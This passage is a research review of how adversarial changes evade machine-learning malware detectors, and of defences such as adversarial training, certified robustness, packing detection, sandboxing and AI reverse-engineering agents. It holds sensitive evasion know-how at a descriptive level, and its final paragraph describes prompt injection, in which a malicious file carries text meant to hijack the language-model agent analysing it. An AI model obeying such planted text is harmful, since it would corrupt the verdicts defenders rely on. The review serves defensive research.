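Demetrio and colleagues tested 104 malicious files, 46 of them packed, against three detector designs: MalConv, the deeper raw-byte network that Coull and Gardner had studied, and boosted trees using EMBER's features. They set every detection threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. The versions trained on EMBER detected 92% to 96% of ordinary malware at that rate.

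Attackers with full knowledge of the detector did best. The most effective changes worked against most of the networks while altering about 2% of the bytes the networks read. Attackers who could only query the detector, up to 3,000 times per file, did less well.

In a third test, the researchers ran the other detectors on files altered to fool one network. Some of these files also fooled other raw-byte networks, but none of the attacks affected the boosted trees. Byte-level measurements are only a small part of the trees' input, so changing a few thousand bytes barely alters it. One kind of attack, which added content taken from harmless programs, did work on the trees when the attacker could query them.

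*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also reports that programs altered to fool one detector are generally less effective against others. It suggests combining several detectors. This should help most against attackers who can't test their files on the whole combination.

MalConv's output doesn't depend on where content sits in a file. This protects it when sections move but leaves it vulnerable to deliberate changes, because added content can affect the result from any position if the network's filters respond to it strongly enough. The deeper network keeps some information about position, and Demetrio and colleagues found that only changes that shifted existing content worked well against it. These changes also inserted optimised bytes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. Still, it suggests that using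 position makes a network more resistant to some added content but more sensitive to rearrangement.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. In one of their results, a type of change that failed against MalConv when the attacker had full knowledge succeeded when the attacker could only send queries. Unlike the query attack, the full-knowledge attack relied on the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. The gradient was mostly zero in the area under attack, so the full-knowledge attack had nothing to guide it.

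A much larger comparison appeared in July 2026. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 detectors on the same files and attacked them with changes of increasing size, from small edits to additions of whole megabytes. Their robustness score is the area under a curve of detection rate against the size of the change, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows five of the detectors, each of which the attacker could query up to 500 times per file:

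| Detector | F1 on ordinary files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Deeper raw-byte network, reading the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Raw-byte network that looks for short byte sequences | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Image network (ResNet-18) | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The five detectors are almost equally accurate on ordinary files, so accuracy alone does not show which ones an attacker could fool. The result in the fourth row contrasts sharply with that of Fleshman and colleagues' n-gram model, which also relies on short byte sequences and was the most robust detector in their random-edit test. The two models differ in design and training data, but the contrast fits the argument that blind tests reveal little about deliberate attacks.

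Very large changes take up most of the range of sizes, so the scores probably reflect large additions more than small edits. This may make the network that reads only the first 100 KB look more robust than it is, since it never reads anything added beyond that point. The boosted trees' score of 0.80 comes from attackers without full knowledge of the model, and a better-informed attacker could presumably do more damage. Ponte and colleagues used only unpacked malware for these attacks.

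Commercial products combine several detectors, which makes them harder to study. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a research system modelled on such products. The system checks files against signatures first, then with boosted trees that use EMBER features, and finally with a neural network that classifies a program by its behaviour in an emulator. Because the last stage is slow, a file reaches it only if the trees' score is inconclusive.

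The researchers gave attackers knowledge of none of the system's parts, only the signatures, only the trees, or both. They altered 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven malware families, and found that better-informed attackers evaded the system more effectively. The attacks also slowed the system down. To save time, the system skips the last stage for files that look harmless enough to the trees, and attackers can exploit this. Training the later stages on fewer files, which also saves computing power, made the system even less robust.

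All of these figures describe research models. The closest to a product was a version of the deeper network that Demetrio and colleagues tested, which had been trained on 16.3 million files from a company's own collection. It was no safer against an attacker with full knowledge, and even without an attack it detected only about half of the malware in EMBER's test set. Ponte and colleagues say that industrial secrecy makes systematic tests of commercial systems largely infeasible, but they cite a case where partial knowledge was enough to beat one.

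### Whether the altered malware still works

An evasion rate means little if the altered files no longer work. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes files that follow the format's rules but fail to run, files that run but no longer carry out their malicious actions, and files that keep their full malicious function. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) requires an altered file to be valid, run, and keep its original payload.

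Many studies rely on the design of the changes to ensure that altered files still work. Demetrio and colleagues developed their changes using a Windows 10 virtual machine but did not run every altered file. Changes designed to be safe can still break a program. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues reused earlier attack software on a much larger set of programs and found that it sometimes altered the same bytes twice in one pass, which may have broken some files. Fixing this did not noticeably reduce the attacks' success. They also used seven changes from another group, five of which occasionally produced invalid programs.

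Some figures that appear to measure working malware only measure file structure. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that attacks that preserve a program's function succeeded 24.9% of the time against its defence. Its checks cover the file's structure, sections, import table and entropy. Of the altered files, 92.4% passed these checks and 29.3% evaded detection. Multiplying these rates gives 27.1%, close to the 27.0% reported as keeping their function, and multiplying by 92.4% again gives about 25%. The other rows of results follow the same pattern. The 24.9% therefore seems to come from applying the structural pass rate twice, rather than from a separate test of what the programs do.

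Checking properly whether an altered program still works means running it and the original and comparing their behaviour, as *Tarallo* (2025) did for attacks on detectors that analyse behaviour. According to that paper, the same malware can act differently from one run to the next, so a difference in a single comparison may be due to chance rather than damage. Broken files could explain an evasion rate above 90% only if a large share of the altered files no longer worked.

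### Training on altered files

Adversarial training adds altered files to the training data, choosing the alterations to fool the detector as it currently stands. For a file x with correct label y, it tries to minimise

½ max over x′ in P(x) of L(f(x′), y) + ½ L(f(x), y)

where L measures how wrong the detector f is, and P(x) is the set of altered versions that still work. The first half looks for the most damaging version of the file and trains on that. The second half keeps the detector accurate on ordinary files. As the detector improves, old alterations stop fooling it, so the software has to keep searching for new ones.

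That search takes a lot of computing time. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their training data would take about 31 years at the speed of an earlier attack. They made the software faster, limited the search time for each alteration, and divided the work among thirteen servers. A training run then took one to ten days.

They trained MalConv against three types of attack, in which the attacker replaced instructions with equivalent ones, moved blocks of code, or added content that never runs. The attacker in the tests had full knowledge of the network. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 100 malicious programs, and how much ordinary malware the network detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

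| Training | Instructions replaced | Code moved | Content added | Ordinary malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96.1% |
| On replaced instructions | 10% | 81% | 83% | 95.4% |
| On moved code | 15% | 14% | 65% | 94.8% |
| On added content | 16% | 66% | 30% | 90.1% |
| On all three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91.2% |

The second and third rows are averages over several training runs. The best single runs cut the success rate of instruction replacement to 6% and that of code moving to 5%.

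These gains are large, and the attacks used in training were much weaker than those used in the tests. Training on replaced instructions or moved code barely affected ordinary detection, but training on all three attacks raised the share of ordinary malware that the network missed from 3.9% to 8.8%. Lucas and colleagues also tried an earlier defence, which hides a random quarter of the code from the network. It performed far worse, cutting the success rate of code moving only from 86% to 65% and reducing ordinary detection to 56%.

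Training on one attack gave uneven protection against others. Training on moved code helped against replaced instructions, perhaps because both attacks alter code in similar ways, but training on replaced instructions did little against moved code. The network trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of malware altered with the seven changes from the other group, which included renaming and adding sections, compared with 23% for the original network.

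Training the network on random alterations protected it much less than training it on alterations chosen to fool it. When the network was trained on randomly moved code, the attacker still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after similar training on chosen alterations. For added content, the figures were 79% and 30%. Training on random instruction replacements gave no protection, though that training run was shorter. So a company that adds randomly altered malware to its training data shouldn't expect much protection from an adaptive attacker. This may partly explain why retraining gave such erratic results in Catalano and colleagues' experiments.

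More aggressive training can also make a detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on files with larger amounts of added content, ordinary detection fell from 96% to 17%. The network separated malicious from benign files so poorly that it needed a very high threshold to keep false positives at 0.1%. Malware could easily score below that threshold, and all three attacks succeeded about 94% of the time.

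The experiments altered only unpacked, 32-bit programs. Lucas and colleagues note that the original MalConv also detects packed malware well (93.0%, compared with 97.2% for unpacked malware). But the training and test files came from a random split of one collection, so the training files probably included most of the packers used in the test files. These detection rates also don't show how well adversarial training works on packed files.

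### Proving that small changes cannot matter

Training can leave a weakness that nobody has thought to test. A robustness certificate avoids this by proving that no change within a stated size can alter the verdict on a particular file. RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, measures size by edit distance: the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into the other. It works as follows:

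1. Make many copies of the file and delete bytes from each at random. Every byte has the same chance p of deletion, for example 99.5%.
2. Give each shortened copy to a version of MalConv that has been trained on such copies.
3. Take a vote. The verdict with the most votes wins.
4. Classify a second, larger batch of copies to find a cautious estimate, μ, of the share that support this verdict.
5. Calculate from μ and p how many bytes an attacker could change without reversing the result.

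The last step rests on a simple idea. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. The chance that a copy loses all r of them is pʳ, and such a copy contains no trace of the attack. In the worst case, every copy that keeps at least one altered byte votes the wrong way. The attack can then take away at most 1 − pʳ of the votes, so the share supporting the original verdict is at least

μ − 1 + pʳ

The verdict is safe as long as this is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that replacing bytes is the attacker's best option, so the same limit covers insertions and deletions. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

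r = ⌊log(3/2 − μ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p at 99.5%, the radius depends on the vote like this:

| Share of copies that support the verdict | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100% | 138 bytes |
| 95% | 119 bytes |
| 90% | 101 bytes |
| 75% | 57 bytes |

On one collection, the certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of test files the verdict was correct and no change of up to 128 bytes could reverse it. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence, because it relies on a sample of copies. The median radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file.

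A guarantee of this size has some use. Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written signatures on real programs and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could defeat most of those signatures with a smaller change than the certificate allows. The guarantee would also cover the mildest polymorphism. In one family that Vitale examined, the samples differed only in a 32-byte string. If the detector caught one of them with a typical certified radius, we could say with the same 95% confidence that it would catch the rest.

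Section reordering is far outside the limit. Moving a block of 4,096 bytes can take up to 8,192 edits, because each byte has to be deleted from one place and inserted in another. That is about 60 times the median radius. Packing is even further outside the limit because it rewrites most of the file. The proof gives no guarantee for such files, though the detector may still detect them.

Deleting more bytes would extend the guarantee to more edits, but it would leave the network less data to classify. Covering 8,192 edits would require a deletion rate p of about 99.992%, even if the vote were unanimous. Each copy of a one-million-byte file would then keep about 85 bytes. Accuracy had already fallen to 83.7% at a deletion rate of 99.9%, which would keep about 1,000 bytes of the same file.

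A different voting rule helps somewhat. Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so the detector can require fewer votes for a malicious verdict than for a benign one. With suitable settings, this raised the median radius for malware to 582 bytes and reduced the radius for benign files, while the error rates stayed about the same.

The method lowers ordinary accuracy, from 98.9% to 96.5% on the collection with the best results and from 98.9% to 86.9% on a larger one, where the median radius was just 68 bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector can remain accurate after such heavy deletion because malware may be easy to detect in both collections, perhaps from clues such as file size that remain when most bytes are gone. Their unoptimised software took about nine seconds to classify a one-megabyte file.

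Random deletion had mixed results against changes beyond the certified radius. It reduced the success rate of attackers who moved code with full knowledge of the network from 94.1% to 74.5% in one collection and from 73.8% to 56.7% in the other. When attackers added sections from harmless programs, their success rate fell from 99.2% to 54.1% in one collection but rose from 76.2% to 100% in the other. The added sections had a median size of about two megabytes, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these sections overwhelm the signs of malware.

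### Later certificates

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes a related approach, in which the detector splits a file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. If the vote across twelve chunks is ten to two for "malicious", an attacker who overwrites bytes in only three chunks can change at most three votes, so the result would still be at least seven to five. This holds however many bytes change within those three chunks, so this kind of certificate can cover thousands of bytes. But inserting data near the start of a file can shift everything after it into different chunks, and this simple argument then fails. Moving sections causes the same problem unless they line up with the chunks.

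Certified detectors had disappointing results in EXE-Bench, a benchmark by Ponte and colleagues. MalConv's robustness score was 0.18 without a certificate and between 0.05 and 0.14 with one. The deeper raw-byte network's score fell from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62. Two weaker networks improved in most certified versions, but none of those versions scored above 0.19. The certified detectors also faced an easier test, because attacking them directly took too much computing power and the researchers instead used files altered to fool other detectors. The scores don't contradict the proofs, since many of the changes were much larger than the certificates cover.

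*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) takes an approach that need not limit the size of a change. It observes that malware writers can use only certain kinds of change, and describes a robust detector as a preprocessing step followed by a function f that never decreases. This means that if every number in a feature list x′ is at least as large as the matching number in x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x). Adding features therefore never makes a file look less malicious, however many imports or strings from harmless programs an attacker adds.

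For this guarantee to hold, the detector can't treat an added feature as evidence that a file is harmless, yet previous sections described models that depend heavily on such evidence, including digital certificates and embedded archives. The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove features that the preprocessing step leaves in, and packing removes such features from imports, strings and code. The paper's practical system, ERDALT, uses examples of attacks to learn what attackers can do. Its robustness is therefore empirical, and a kind of change missing from those examples could still defeat it.

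## Does unpacking or running the file solve the problem?

Unpacking a program or watching it run recovers much of the evidence that packing hides, but neither works on every file. Unpackers handle simple, familiar packers well but can fail on others. Running a program should get past any packer, because the program has to unpack itself to work. But each run takes minutes, and some malware hides its behaviour when it detects a test machine. Tools that recognise packed files have become much better and help defenders decide which files to unpack or run, but they don't show whether a file is malicious.

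### Recognising packed files

Alkhateeb and colleagues describe how an antivirus engine handles packing. It checks whether a file is packed, identifies the packer, applies a matching unpacking routine and then classifies the result. The engine wastes time if it wrongly flags a file as packed, and if it misses the packing, it classifies a file whose contents it can't read.

Many tools first decide whether a file is packed by measuring its entropy. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025) notes that different tools use thresholds from 6.5 to 7.4, mostly chosen by experience. Entropy also ignores the order of the bytes. LISTEN and SILENT have the same entropy because they contain the same letters, and a packer can likewise disguise a program without raising its entropy.

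Pack-ALM checks whether a file's bytes make sense as code. It translates the whole file, including its data, into processor instructions. Almost any bytes translate into something, but packed data produces nonsense, such as an instruction that refers to an address far outside the program. Ordinary data also produces odd instructions, but in more regular patterns.

Pack-ALM uses RoBERTa, a language model originally designed for text. It first learned what normal programs look like by predicting hidden or altered parts of instructions in 4,207 unpacked programs. It then learned to label each stretch of a file as instructions, ordinary data or packed data. A simpler classifier uses those labels to decide whether the file is packed.

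Li and colleagues tested it on packers that were absent from the training data:

| Method | Unpacked benign files called packed | Files from standard packers recognised | Low-entropy packed malware recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.3% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Detect It Easy | 0% | 87.6% | 1.0% |
| Entropy of at least 7 | 17.3% | 76.4% | 0.03% |

The last column covers 13,553 files from a collection of low-entropy malware, so the entropy rule was bound to fail there. The failure of Detect It Easy is more informative, because several counts of packed files in malware collections rely on that tool and may be too low. Labels made by other means can also be wrong. Li and colleagues found 1,484 programs in the low-entropy collection that were labeled "not packed" but unpacked themselves when run.

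Pack-ALM handles unfamiliar packers far better than the malware detectors in earlier sections, probably because its task is easier. Packed data typically makes up about 80% of a packed program, while similar-looking data usually makes up less than 10% of an unpacked one. However, the false positive rate may be higher than 0.3% on other files. All the unpacked test files were benign programs from SourceForge, a software download site that also supplied some of the training files, and unpacked malware might look different.

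*PackHero* describes a tool for the next step, naming the packer. The tool extracts the part of the call graph that belongs to the restoring routine, about three functions on average, and compares it with stored examples. With 100 examples from each of nine packers, its average F1 was 98.3%. With ten examples each, it was 93.7%, so an antivirus company could add a new packer quickly after finding a few samples. The researchers then tested the tool on other versions of the same packers, giving it examples of only one version of each. It recognised 16 of 19 versions but no files from the other three.

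PackHero assumes that a file is packed, and its developers acknowledge that it often gives false positives on unpacked files. When Li and colleagues used it to detect packing, it failed to process about a third of the unpacked programs and wrongly labelled 53% of the rest as packed. A company would need to combine it with a tool like Pack-ALM.

Alkhateeb and colleagues also built two networks that detect packing rather than malice, but theirs classify images of files. The packed and unpacked groups are each about half malicious and half benign, and the networks were 96.5% and 96.2% accurate. A random forest given just 24 measurements of each image's texture reached 94.8%, which suggests that packing is easy to detect. Alkhateeb and colleagues do not explain how they confirmed that the 4,710 malicious files labelled "non-packed" were unpacked. This matters because nearly all of the supposedly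 unpacked malware that Aghakhani and colleagues checked by hand contained unpacking code.

The paper's test on an unknown packer used 2,866 benign programs packed with a modified crypter and 3,661 benign programs that the paper describes as unpacked. One sentence in the paper says that all the samples came from the crypter, but the results show the two groups separately. Detect It Easy recognised the original crypter but missed every file from the modified one. The better network identified most of the packed files, but the paper shows this only in charts of the network's confidence and gives no detection rate. Testing one crypter is also not enough to support a general claim about unknown packers.

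Even detecting packing perfectly would be nearly useless for identifying malware, because so many benign programs are packed too. It would also leave a lot of work, since more than half of the files in the BODMAS collection would need unpacking.

### Unpacking before classifying

For a simple packer, software can reverse the compression without running the program. UPX comes with a decompressor that does this. For other packers, an unpacking tool usually lets the program restore itself and then copies the result from memory.

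Many tools that copy a program from memory assume that the whole original is there at some moment, so they capture only a fragment if the packer restores it piece by piece. To undo code virtualisation, someone has to translate the code from the packer's private instruction set back into ordinary instructions. Alkhateeb and colleagues write that this takes a lot of computing power and often manual work.

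An unpacker can also fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues describe incompletely unpacked files, which no longer contain packed data but still have remnants of the unpacking routine. Signature tools such as Detect It Easy look for that routine, so they can mistake these files for packed ones. A malware detector that has learned to associate the routine with malware could still be biased against the unpacked program.

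*Delphi Scanner* measures how much successful unpacking helps one detector, a network that reads only a program's imported functions. The researchers took 106 malicious programs packed with UPX, unpacked them with the UPX decompressor and tested both versions. The network detected 92.08% of the packed versions and 97.16% of the unpacked ones, so unpacking prevented almost two-thirds of the misses.

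The difference is only about five programs. There may also have been fewer packed files than the 106 reported, because 93 out of 101 gives 92.08% but no whole number out of 106 does. Five packed files may have had too few readable imports for the network to process, since the researchers excluded such files from their main dataset. If so, counting those five as missed would lower the detection rate on packed files to 87.7% and make unpacking look more valuable.

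UPX is also unusually easy to reverse, and the comparison could include only files that the decompressor unpacked. Li and colleagues point out that malware writers often customise UPX, which can stop the standard decompressor from working. The result is best read as showing how much unpacking helps when it is easy to do.

The experiment contained no packed benign programs, so it can't show whether unpacking reduces false alarms. That would be the more useful finding, given how many harmless packed programs other detectors flag. Unpacking ought to help, because it removes the restoring routine and brings back the imports. The network would still make its ordinary mistakes, though. It flagged 4.0% of benign programs in the main test. (The paper gives 2.0%, because it divides the false alarms by all the test files instead of the benign ones.)

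The other robustness tests in *Delphi Scanner* have similar limits. The network detected 89.13% of 5,647 recent malware samples from a public sharing site, compared with 94.68% of the malware in the main test. It also detected 95% to 98% of malware altered in three ways. Two of those changes did not affect the imports, which are the network's only input, so they could hardly have affected its results. The third added harmless imports. The paper does not describe a search for the most effective changes, so these results are weak evidence of how the network would perform against an adaptive attacker.

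### Running the program

Detecting malware by its behaviour doesn't require identifying the packer. *MLxPack* (Sun, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with static analysis on 107,599 programs, about 70,000 of them packed with one of ten packers. It used 36 static measurements of each program, mostly summaries of its control-flow graph and its use of common libraries. Another 14 came from a sandbox report and included counts of system calls and network connections.

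They trained seven types of model. The random forest was among the best, with these approximate F1 scores:

| Programs in training and test | Static measurements | Sandbox measurements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Packed | 73–76% | 85% | 90% |
| All | up to 82% | over 80% | 93% |

Sun and colleagues report that combining static and sandbox measurements improves results by 2% to 3% over sandbox measurements alone. The random forest's gain on packed files was somewhat larger. A company that already has a static detector would care more about the gain over static measurements alone, which was about 15 percentage points on packed files. On unpacked files, the combination did no better than sandbox measurements alone.

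The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of running programs. The static measurements left out most header fields and all byte sequences, yet Aghakhani and colleagues found that a model using only header fields was over 90% accurate when trained and tested on the same packer. Two of the 14 sandbox measurements, the numbers of imports and resources, describe the file rather than its behaviour, and the number of resources was among the most important measurements for most of the models.

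Sun and colleagues may also have labelled packed programs as unpacked. They used the data of Aghakhani and colleagues, whose cleaned collection had 4,396 unpacked benign programs and no unpacked malware. Yet Sun and colleagues list 12,472 unpacked benign programs and 25,065 unpacked malicious ones. They may have counted every program as unpacked unless the earlier researchers had packed it themselves, although most of those programs were already packed when collected. If so, the first row of the table doesn't show performance on unpacked files.

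Dambra and colleagues used richer static features and got more mixed results. Behavioural features worked better than static ones on new malware families but worse on known families. Running programs is therefore a useful addition to static analysis, but it isn't always more accurate.

Running a file takes much longer than scanning it. VirusTotal received 680,000 new samples a day in 2020, and running each one for five minutes, the limit that Dambra and colleagues set, would keep about 2,400 virtual machines busy around the clock. The detector in *Delphi Scanner* needs about 50 milliseconds per file, mostly to read the file's structure, so a single machine could process a day's samples in less than ten hours. Running suspicious programs on a customer's own computer is even harder. *PackHero* notes that the antivirus product needs deep system privileges to run untrusted code and that the virtual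 machine slows the computer down.

Malware can also resist observation. Sun and colleagues noticed that many of their packed samples contained defences against debugging, the close monitoring of a program as it runs. *PackHero* compares its static method with PackGenome, which writes signatures for a packer by recording packed programs as they run. For the packer with the strongest defences against observation, PackGenome's signatures recognised 31% of files, while PackHero's method recognised all of them. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to these defences.

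A common compromise is to run only the files that a fast static detector can't classify confidently. *Delphi Scanner* suggests sending uncertain or high-entropy files to a sandbox. The entropy part of that rule would miss nearly all the low-entropy packed malware in the tests by Li and colleagues, so a tool like Pack-ALM would be a better way to choose which files to run. Attackers can also target any such rule, as Ponte and colleagues found with their layered system.

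### AI agents that reverse-engineer files

Human experts settle the hardest cases by reverse engineering, or working out what the code does from the finished program. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI agent for this work (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, a language model uses standard analysis tools to identify the file type and map the paths through the code, then examines the program function by function. It records evidence for each conclusion, and a separate tool checks the final report against that evidence. The agent can also use sandboxes that analyse memory, so it should be able to examine some packed programs after they unpack themselves in memory.

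Microsoft tested the agent twice. One test used a public collection of Windows drivers, which are programs that let the system control hardware. The agent caught 83% of the malicious drivers (a recall of 0.83) and flagged 2% of the benign ones. Of the drivers it flagged, 98% were malicious (a precision of 0.98).

The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify. The agent had a precision of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 4%. Its recall was 0.26, so it missed about three-quarters of the malware, but the files it caught would otherwise have had to wait for a human expert.

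The precision depends heavily on the mix of files. If m is the malicious share, D the detection rate (another name for recall) and F the false positive rate, then

precision = mD / (mD + (1 − m)F)

Microsoft's three figures imply that slightly more than half of the hard files were malicious. If only one file in a hundred were malicious, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 6%. The agent is therefore much better suited to checking files that are already suspicious than to scanning everything on a computer.

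Neither test reports results for packed files separately, so the scores don't show how well the agent handles packing. Microsoft says that protection against reverse engineering is not a clear sign of malicious or benign software, which is the right starting point for judging a packed program. Microsoft's undated project page, *Project Ire*, gives the same driver scores and no newer ones. Language models have improved considerably since August 2025, so a current agent might do much better.

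Later research on such agents has mostly looked at other tasks. *Reveree* (2026) tests them on reverse-engineering puzzles from security contests, and *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) covers naming the methods an attacker uses. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) is more relevant to packing. It uses language models to audit 230 malicious and 25 benign Android apps, and records which of the malicious ones are packed. It doesn't assess other kinds of obfuscation in the packed apps, on the grounds that packing already hides the main malicious content and accounts for most of the difficulty.

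Unlike ordinary detectors, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a malicious file contains text written to hijack the language model that reads it. Zeltser (2026), in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, therefore recommends running the agent in an isolated lab and having a human analyst verify its findings. He also advises hiding earlier reports on the file, because the agent may reuse their conclusions. If those reports came from antivirus products that flag packed software, the agent could repeat a false alarm without unpacking the file.
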